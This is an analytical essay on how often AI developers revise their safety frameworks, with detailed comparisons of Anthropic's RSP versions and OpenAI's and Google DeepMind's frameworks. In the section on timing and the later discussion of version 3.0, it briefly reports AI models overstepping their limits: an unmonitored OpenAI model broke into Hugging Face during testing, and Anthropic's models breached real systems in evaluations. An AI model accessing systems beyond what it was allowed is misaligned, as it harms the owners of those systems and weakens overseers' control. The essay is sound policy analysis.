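# How often AI developers revise their safety frameworks, and how much to rely on later improvement

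## What AI safety frameworks are and why their revision matters

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. The risks include help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that take over AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are the best known. Developers began publishing these documents voluntarily in 2023. California and the European Union have since attached some legal duties to them, but each developer still writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and decides when to revise it.

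Critics have found many weaknesses in these frameworks. Defenders often reply that a framework is an early attempt that the developer can improve later. This prediction may well be right, and anyone can check it against what developers have done so far.

### What a framework contains

The fullest comparison of AI safety frameworks is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The paper sorts the contents of twelve frameworks under nine headings.

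A developer starts by choosing risk areas, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. OpenAI tracks these three, grouping chemical weapons with biological ones, while Google DeepMind also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Within each area, the developer usually sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. It then tests its models to see how close they are to these thresholds. Seven of the twelve developers also commit to drawing out a model's full ability during testing, because a test that misses some of that ability makes the model look safer than it is.

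Safeguards come in two main kinds. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Others limit what users can do with the model, through filters, monitoring and restricted access. Some developers also say they will stop deploying or developing a model if the safeguards are not ready. The rest of a framework covers governance (who decides, who sees the test results, how staff can report a breach) and how the document can be amended.

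METR also found that all twelve frameworks have a provision for updates, but only nine have capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's framework, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. A model at High can significantly worsen an existing kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical poses a kind of threat with no precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is at Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access but nobody guiding each step, it can find unknown flaws across many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

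In August 2026 OpenAI tested an upcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, OpenAI then paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The new measures included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection for the weights. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level. This is roughly how a framework should work, and OpenAI deserves some credit for acting while it was still unsure.

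The first version of the framework defined the Critical threshold differently. A model would reach it by developing working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects", or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal (OpenAI, 2023). A model could meet a standard of "many well-protected systems" well before it met one of "all software projects". OpenAI acknowledged then that its levels were "speculative" and said it would keep refining them.

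### Where the form came from

METR proposed in 2023 that developers say in advance which AI abilities they could handle with their present protections, and hold back from going further until those protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with a version it labelled "Beta", and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024.

Also in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting of governments and AI companies. They agreed to publish frameworks for evaluating and managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR listed twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

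That leaves eight of the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running index, listed six that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR did not include either company in the twelve. This latest full count is nearly a year old, so more than twelve signatories may now have published frameworks.

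A developer can publish a safety framework without committing to much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers and found commitments so vague that a reader would struggle to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A developer that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, triple the median of about 18%. By July 2026 five of the largest developers had published fuller versions, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

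The 54% figure means that much of the available improvement needs no new science, because some competitor has already written it down. This makes later improvement look feasible, but it also makes lack of knowledge a poor excuse for many of the present gaps.

### The promise to revise

Developers openly say they expect to change their frameworks. OpenAI called its framework a "living document" in 2023 and kept the phrase in version 2. Anthropic uses the same phrase for the RSP. The amendment provisions that METR collected commit developers to quite different things, as this selection shows.

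| Developer | What it undertakes to do | Who decides on a change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) | Publish the new text before it takes effect and log the differences | Board of Directors, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Review the framework, and "potentially update" it, at least once a year | The company's standard decision process, on a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group |
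| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | Update at least once a year, sooner if there is reason to doubt that the framework is adequate | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version |
| Microsoft | Discuss possible improvements every six months | Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes before adoption |
| G42 | Commission an outside review every year | Executive Leadership Committee |
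| Magic | Possibly raise its threshold or change its benchmarks | Board of Directors, with input from outside advisers |

Outsiders have a say in some of these procedures. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from its management, and G42 and Magic bring in external reviewers or advisers. But in all six procedures, the company bound by the rules makes the final decision on changing them.

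A promise to review a framework is also weaker than a promise to change it. OpenAI could review its framework once a year, find it sufficient, and keep its promise without changing anything.

Not all the developers promise that changes will make their obligations more demanding, so "living document" does not necessarily mean that a framework will get stricter. Magic wrote that it may raise its threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. Microsoft acknowledged that advances in the science may add requirements or remove the need for existing ones. There is a decent case for this freedom, because if the thresholds of 2023 were guesses, holding a developer to them forever would be a poor way to manage risk. Some early rules will also prove expensive and protect nobody.

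The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, drew a harsher conclusion from the February 2026 RSP. He argued that because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, relying on it depends on trusting Anthropic, and outsiders should treat it as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. If he is right, the best guide outsiders have to future versions is how the developer has behaved with past ones.

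### Three questions inside one promise

Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will have her broken heating fixed. To judge whether he will, she could go by his manner or ask her neighbours what he did for them. Twelve neighbours have reported a heating fault over the years, and the landlord sent a plumber nine times. That 75% is a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The twelve faults are the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the rate. If she used a different class, such as faults in all the landlord's buildings or only those reported in winter, she would probably get a different rate. Often no single class is correct, but some are easier to justify than others.

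The 75% is the chance that a plumber will come, but she wants to be warm. If six of the nine visits left the heating working, and three of those six came before the first frost, her chance of having heat in time is 9/12 × 6/9 × 3/6 = 3/12, or 25%. In that case, the landlord sent a plumber in nine of the twelve cases but got the heating working before the frost in only three.

The claim that a developer can improve its safety framework later combines three separate questions: whether the developer will change the text, whether the change will fix the weakness at issue, and whether the fix will come in time.

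Early signs suggest that AI developers will keep revising the text of their safety frameworks. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework in under two years.

Whether a revision fixes a safety framework depends on what the reader thought was wrong with it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure that the AI would be safe. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". A critic who already thought the pledge too weak would see this as a very large change in the wrong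 direction.

Smaller changes are harder to judge. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it responded by extending the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible, but the change also relaxed a deadline the company had missed. A tally of new versions would count this as a revision without showing whether it fixed a problem.

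When people rely on later improvement, the question they most easily forget is when it will come. The risk depends on how long a developer builds or deploys models while a weakness in its framework remains, and on whether dangerous abilities arrive in that time. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model because, by its chief scientist's account, the company had underestimated what it could do. In August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building. The new text will come too late for that incident. However, OpenAI did not wait for the rewrite to make new monitoring mandatory for its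 most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% more computing. Practice can improve before the text does, and a count of revisions would miss that improvement as well as the length of exposure.

A second case is Anthropic, which has a threshold for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November 2026, the company amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to state that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The day before, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The finding is therefore a forecast that people can dispute. Still, a fix in 2030 would be of little use to a critic who thinks the RSP is weak on automated AI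 research.

An estimate of what happens within five years would still be useful, because it would put a date on "later" and let people compare one promise with another. The record is too short to provide one yet. The oldest framework, Anthropic's, is just over three years old and will not turn five until September 2028, and even then it will be a single case. Until then, any five-year estimate has to be inferred. One method is to project the short run of revisions forward, which assumes that developers will keep up the pace of a very unusual period. The other is to borrow a base rate from older documents, such as technical standards and voluntary industry codes, which assumes that an AI company treats its own policy much as a standards committee or trade association treats its own.

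## Counting revisions and measuring the time between them

The measured time between revisions depends heavily on what counts as a revision. Anthropic published nine versions of its RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, and a typical version lasted about six weeks before Anthropic replaced it. If only the two big rewrites count, the gaps are 13 and 16 months.

### A rule for sorting versions

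It is safer to classify revisions by what changed than by version number. Developers choose their own version numbers, so a move from 2.2 to 3.0 is not necessarily a bigger change than a move from 3.0 to 3.1, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may number similar changes differently. A major revision changes a framework's capability thresholds, its required safeguards, or what the developer must do if those safeguards are missing. A minor revision clarifies, corrects or adjusts procedure without changing any of these.

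Taken literally, this rule makes five of Anthropic's six point releases (in-between versions, such as 2.1 or 3.4) major, because Anthropic altered a threshold or a safeguard at least slightly in each. That seems too generous, since people who say a weak framework can be improved later usually mean more than a slight change.

A version should therefore count as major only if it reworks thresholds, safeguards or consequences across the framework. A version that changes only a few entries is minor, though a careful count should note that the changes were substantive. Where to draw this line is a judgement call, and the choice changes the typical gap between major versions by a factor of about two.

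### Anthropic's six point releases

Anthropic is the easiest developer to check because it keeps a changelog at the back of its policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an entry for each of the nine versions.

**Version 2.1** (March 2025) is the hardest of the six to classify. Anthropic added a threshold for AI that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also split its threshold for automated AI research in two, with one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

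When Anthropic added new thresholds in version 2.1, it had not yet written the safeguards for the CBRN one, so the addition was not a clear strengthening. Six weeks later, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still only expected that this threshold would require its next level of protection, which it planned to describe in a future update. In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. Overall, version 2.1 added to the existing scheme without reworking it, so it is a minor revision, though there is a good case for calling it major.

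**Version 2.2** (May 2025) was numbered as a minor update, and Anthropic called it "a minor revision" that amended a footnote. The footnote was about which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard must stop. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's name for its tiers of safeguards, and this standard is meant to keep non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

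Anthropic argued that the weapons threat at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get one through a jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's filters) than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because weights can be copied, so a single theft could give many people an unguarded model.

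When Anthropic adopted version 2.2, it still held all its models to the lower ASL-2 standard, so the change did not relax the protection of any existing model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Version 2.2 changed little of the text but clearly weakened the framework, so counting it as evidence of improvement would be a mistake.

**Version 3.1** (April 2026) followed the February rewrite by five weeks. Readers had noticed that the new threshold for automated research, AI that compressed two years of progress into one, could mean either AI that doubled the pace at which capabilities improve or AI that doubled researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is probably harder to meet because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic also made explicit that it could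 pause development even where the policy did not require it.

Anthropic described this release in two slightly different ways. It wrote on its web page that neither update significantly changed the substance of the policy, and in the changelog that the threshold edit involved "some substantive changes" to match its underlying intent. Both can be true, but somebody sorting versions by the developer's own description would classify this one differently depending on which they read.

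**Version 3.2** (later in April 2026) is the only one of the six revisions that is minor by any definition. It gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the danger from its models, and to approve the reviewers. No threshold or safeguard changed, although a critic worried about Anthropic assessing its own models might care more about this revision than about the other five.

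**Version 3.3** (May 2026) revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold now concerns a model that could stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these experts in the world. Anthropic also adjusted how it reports on individual models between its regular Risk Reports.

**Version 3.4** (July 2026) changed the automated-research threshold again. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. For the acceleration test, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation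 caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and become three times as efficient with it, for a ninefold gain. A doubled year would have to match two such years, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one (2 × 9).

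In July, Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but something else slowed it down, leaving progress no faster than before. This applies even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace suggests that this has not begun. That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also means that AI could take over a large share of the research without the threshold being met. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the July wording did not make it impossible to meet.

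Version 3.4 also added a requirement that Anthropic disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report, but loosened the requirement to share the fully unredacted version internally. Anthropic now has to share it with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who have regular clearance. The company evidently thought the threshold edits worth pointing out, since its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists them first among the changes to the RSP since the previous report.

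Version 2.0 changed enough to count as a major revision. In it, Anthropic redefined its safety levels, added one threshold, downgraded another to a trigger for further testing, and made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive. A stricter reader might exclude it because the main elements of the first RSP carried over into versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. These included capability levels with matching safeguards and a commitment to pause if the safeguards were not ready. On that view, Anthropic has made only one major revision, after 889 days.

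### The dates and the gaps

The table shows every numbered version from the three developers with the longest records. The dates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from those companies' own lists.

| Version | Date | Days since previous version | Days since previous major revision or first version | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** 1.0 | 19 Sep 2023 | – | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 Oct 2024 | 392 | 392 | Major |
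| 2.1 | 31 Mar 2025 | 167 | – | Minor, with substance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | – | Minor, with substance |
| 3.0 | 24 Feb 2026 | 286 | 497 | Major |
| 3.1 | 2 Apr 2026 | 37 | – | Minor, with substance |
| 3.2 | 29 Apr 2026 | 27 | – | Minor |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | – | Minor, with substance |
| 3.4 | 8 Jul 2026 | 43 | – | Minor, with substance |
| **OpenAI** "Beta" | 18 Dec 2023 | – | – | First version |
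| 2 | 15 Apr 2025 | 484 | 484 | Major |
| **Google DeepMind** 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | 263 | 263 | Major |
| 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | 230 | 230 | Major |
| 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | 207 | – | Minor, going by its number |

The five major revisions came after gaps of 230, 263, 392, 484 and 497 days. The median gap is 392 days, or about 13 months.

Two of Google DeepMind's entries are open to dispute. Version 3.0 largely extended an existing scheme to new risks, and if it is counted as minor for that reason, the median of the remaining four gaps rises to 438 days. Version 3.1 is listed as minor only because of its version number, and the rule was supposed to replace that weak method of classifying revisions. Counting version 3.1 as major lowers the median to 328 days.

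Anthropic published four point releases in the 134 days after version 3.0, then none in the 125 days up to 10 November 2026. Version 3.1 answered readers' questions about the rewrite, and version 3.4 dealt with further problems in the same threshold. This looks more like corrections to a new document than a routine of monthly improvement.

The 392-day median also leaves out the time since each developer's latest major revision. As of 10 November 2026, this was 259 days for Anthropic, 414 for Google DeepMind and 574 for OpenAI. OpenAI's current gap is already longer than any of the five completed gaps. The company does not appear to have published the rewrite it announced in August, so version 2 is still in effect.

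Leaving out these unfinished gaps makes developers seem to revise their frameworks faster than they do, much as a doctor would underestimate how long patients survive by studying only those who had died. Medical researchers correct for this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which includes each unfinished case for as long as it has lasted. OpenAI's current gap, for example, counts as still open at 392, 484 and 497 days. Including all eight gaps, five finished and three unfinished, raises the median from 392 days to 484.

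| What the reader counts | Gaps | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Every version | 12 | 187 days |
| Major revisions, plus Anthropic's minor ones with substance | 10 | 199 days |
| Major revisions only | 5 | 392 days |
| Major revisions only, with unfinished gaps included | 8 | 484 days |

The row to use depends on the weakness. The 199-day figure fits a complaint that one threshold is badly worded, because a point release can fix wording. Anthropic, for example, has edited its automated-research threshold twice since February. Answering the objection that a framework lacks outside enforcement, or is too lenient on the developer when safeguards are missing, would need a bigger change, which is likely to take longer.

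Another useful summary is the revision rate, the number of major revisions per framework per year. By 10 November 2026, the three frameworks had existed for a combined 8.5 years and had gone through five major revisions. That is a rate of 0.59 a year, or one revision every 20 months. Using only the completed gaps would give a rate of 0.98 a year, which is much too high.

All of these figures are rough. Five completed gaps from three companies is very little data, and the gaps show no common trend. Google DeepMind's second gap was shorter than its first, while Anthropic's second was longer than its first.

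### The other nine developers

Of the nine other developers on METR's list, Magic and NAVER published their frameworks in 2024. Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and G42 had published theirs by the end of March 2025. It is harder to establish what the nine have done since.

xAI released a draft in February 2025 and replaced it that August, about six months later. It is tempting to treat the August document as xAI's real first version. But the table starts OpenAI's clock at its "Beta", and it would be inconsistent to treat xAI's draft differently. The Future of Life Institute's finding that five of the largest developers had published fuller versions by July 2026 also means that at least two companies outside the leading three had expanded their documents, though some of that may be writing that new laws required. Several of the rest, Magic and Cohere among them, do not appear to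 have issued a second version.

Leaving out frameworks that have no second version, and so no gap to measure, biases the count towards developers who revise. We can put a rough limit on this effect by assuming that none of the nine frameworks ever had a major revision. By 10 November 2026 each had existed for at least 1.6 years, which adds 14.5 years to the 8.5 from the leading three. On that assumption, the rate for all twelve would be five revisions in 23 years, or about one every four and a half years (0.22 a year).

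The true figure for the group is probably between 0.22 and 0.59. The rate for the leading three is the better guide for claims about OpenAI or Anthropic, because these companies build some of the most capable models and have the most critics reading their frameworks. If a developer has just published its first framework, the rate for all twelve is more relevant, and the expected wait for a revision is longer.

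Some of these developers may also be reviewing their frameworks without changing them, and outsiders cannot count those reviews. Microsoft's six-monthly discussions, for example, would have happened three times between February 2025 and November 2026.

### How counts go wrong

Automated tracking can record revisions that never happened. One tracker of company policies logged "updates" to OpenAI's governance page when only the articles linked from it had changed. Software that compares two copies of a page flags any difference, so a person has to check whether the policy itself has changed.

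Second-hand reports cause the same problem. In October 2026 a blog post reported a new version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP. Anthropic had published version 2.2 seventeen months earlier and had reached version 3.4 by July, so the post contradicts the changelog. The reported revision doesn't belong in a count without a primary source from Anthropic.

It is also easy to miss changes that did happen. The amount a developer writes about a revision is a poor guide to its size. Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0, its most thorough rewrite, has two sentences and a link to a separate post, while the entry for version 3.4 has five numbered points. Anthropic's web page links to redlines (copies with the changes marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. The omission for 3.0 is understandable because a redline of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but that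 reason is weaker for 2.1. The page's summary of 2.1 mentions the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the commitment that Anthropic dropped, so anyone who relied on the summary would have recorded the revision as purely a strengthening.

Anthropic recorded the dropped commitment in its changelog, but a count based on announcements would miss any edit that a developer did not record. The only dependable check is to save each version and compare it with the next, including the footnotes.

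Commitments can also move out of the framework. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has put many of its concrete plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives goals that the company has finished, changed or abandoned. On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project on extreme security from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to put the resources into broader security work first. On 10 July, it reworded a promise about keeping public the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. On 19 October, it retired the whole goal containing that promise, eighteen days after the goal's target date.

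Anthropic was fairly open about its reasons for retiring the goal. It had met parts of it, but had tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely running a new check on training data, which had found nothing its existing reviews missed. In the same October update, Anthropic reported finishing another goal almost three months early. For that goal, it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons.

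None of those three dates matches a new version of the RSP, so a version count misses the early success, the delay and the abandoned goal. Someone tracking Anthropic now has to follow both the RSP and the Roadmap. They should count revisions to each separately, because adding Roadmap edits to the RSP total would make Anthropic seem to revise much more often than a company that keeps all its plans in one document.

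A version count also misses changes in practice, such as OpenAI's new monitoring. More recently, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, after raising the safety and security standards it must meet before training starts. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as steps that "we hope to formalize over time". The RSP was still at version 3.4 that month. If Anthropic later writes the higher standards into the policy, a version count will date the improvement too late. If it never does, it can drop them without publishing a revision.

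## Checking whether revisions repaired weaknesses

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and promised to explain the risks of its models in more detail than any competitor did. Deciding whether version 3.0 improved the RSP overall requires weighing these two changes against each other. It is easier to compare the commitments one at a time before judging the policy as a whole.

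### Comparing two versions

A reviewer can start with the old version, because developers announce what they add more readily than what they drop. The reviewer can write each commitment as one sentence stating who must act, what they must do and what triggers the duty, then find the nearest counterpart in the new version and give it one of four marks.

| Mark | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
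| Strengthened | The developer must do more, act sooner or allow fewer exceptions | Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation |
| Weakened | The developer may do less, act later or allow more exceptions | Anthropic turned a security standard into a recommendation |
| Replaced | A different measure addresses the same risk, and neither is clearly more demanding | Anthropic swapped fixed tests for a written argument that a model is well below a threshold |
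| Unchanged | The duty is the same, even if the wording is new | Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections |

A commitment missing from the new version counts as weakened, and one that appears only in the new version counts as strengthened. When a commitment appears in both, the verb often determines which version is stronger. A developer that says it "will" do something has promised more than one that "aims to" do it, and a developer that "recommends" it has made no promise about its own conduct.

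Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because ten small clarifications do not make up for one lost commitment to pause, and a developer can produce clarifications with little effort.

A commitment can also get stronger without fixing what critics complained about. Reviewers can easily mistake whatever the developer added for what was missing, so it helps to write down what would count as a repair before reading the new version. If the complaint is that nobody outside the company checks its work, a repair might mean that an independent party sees the full evidence before a model's release and is free to publish its disagreements.

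### Version 2.0 of the RSP

The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has eleven entries for the changes made in version 2.0. Some of these changes strengthen the policy and others weaken it.

Anthropic strengthened the policy by adding a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. It also introduced Capability Reports, which gather the evidence about what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, which assess the protections. It promised to seek comments from outside experts on both capabilities and safeguards.

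Other changes reduced what Anthropic had to do. In the first RSP, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help was a trigger for stronger safeguards. In version 2.0, this ability only prompts more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had picked the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought this level of ability called for ASL-3. It also stopped promising to protect its ASL-2 models against distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on the answers of an existing one.

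The largest group of changes replaced numbers and fixed procedures with judgement. Anthropic had set aside 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities during tests, and had kept a sixfold buffer between its models and a threshold. It now promised to match the effort a real attacker would make, and to estimate informally how further training would change the results. It also required a written argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, called an affirmative case, instead of tests chosen in advance.

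Anthropic's reason was that its best tests changed too often to write into a policy. That is believable, and an affirmative case rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. But SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, called the update a step backwards because outsiders can check a number more easily than a judgement. Version 2.0 probably improved Anthropic's testing but also made it harder for outsiders to tell when that testing was poor.

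### The pause commitment and what replaced it

In version 3.0 Anthropic removed the wording that GovAI had taken to imply a pause, and stopped specifying safeguards two levels beyond its current models.

Anthropic also lowered its promises about future security. RAND, a research organisation, grades the protection of model weights from Level 1 to Level 5, and Level 4 is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic had planned to meet roughly this standard for more dangerous models. In version 3.0, Level 4 appears only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it will promote but does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

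Anthropic gave several reasons. If it paused and its competitors did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Governments had done less than it had hoped. It had also become hard to tell whether its models had crossed its thresholds. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial did not show clearly whether the risk was high.

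Anthropic's last reason was that one developer may be unable to meet the highest standards without help, and it cited RAND's judgement that Level 5 is "currently not possible". This is a good reason not to promise Level 5. But Anthropic moved Level 4, so the example supports the change less than it first appears to.

GovAI also said the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force the company into expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its automated-research threshold fits this account, since a threshold is easier to declare when doing so has fewer consequences.

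In return, Anthropic took on new disclosure duties. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every public model and any internal model that poses significantly more risk, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets non-binding goals.

GovAI's researchers were at first "rather negative" about version 3.0, mainly because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They became more positive after studying the new version, because Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably break. Their remaining complaint was that Anthropic still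 sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Anthropic also made smaller cuts that are easy to miss beside the loss of the pause commitment. It removed its threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and with it the promise to make an affirmative case for safety once a model reached that threshold. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, without saying why. The cyber removal looks badly timed, because by August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, Anthropic had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Cyber operations had only ever been a capability under assessment in the RSP, not a formal category, but an improving framework would more likely have made them a formal category than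 dropped them.

A critic who wanted more information about Anthropic's models did well out of version 3.0. A critic who wanted firmer consequences did badly.

### How the escape clause grew

An escape clause lets a developer relax its own commitments in stated circumstances. Anthropic's safety framework had one from the start, and GovAI traced how it changed.

In the 2023 RSP, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, which Anthropic's own AI could help to stop. The second version dropped the emergency requirement. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

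This greatly weakened the pause commitment, because a careless competitor is far more likely than an imminent catastrophe. Yet none of the eleven changelog entries for version 2.0 mentions the change. Many readers still believed the commitment was binding, and GovAI noted that Anthropic did not correct them.

Google DeepMind adopted a similar idea in version 2.0 of its framework, in February 2025. It wrote that its use of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, reasoning that some protections do society little good if only one developer applies them.

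OpenAI followed in April with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

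Fortune (2025) reported this as a willingness to release a model with "critical risk" once a rival had done so. That fairly describes the worst case but omits the conditions, which are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version. Still, the conditions may not constrain OpenAI much. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could be more protective while doing very little. And once one dangerous model is available to everyone, it is easier to argue that a second adds no meaningful risk.

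In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic turned the clause into the normal rule. It used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were careless. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the danger of catastrophe is contained, and Anthropic will match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor cannot make that argument. Anthropic considered such a race likely enough to rewrite its policy around it, so its promises to delay mainly cover situations it does not expect to face.

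Later versions bind developers less tightly at all three companies, not more tightly as a critic might have hoped. There is a serious argument for these changes, because a developer that stops alone may only lose its influence, and a written exception is better than a secret one.

### What OpenAI changed in version 2

OpenAI's most criticised change was to stop tracking persuasion. Under the 2023 framework, a model would have been rated High if it were as persuasive as someone able to change a whole country's politics. It would have been rated Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI thought such a model could be used to control states and interfere with democracy.

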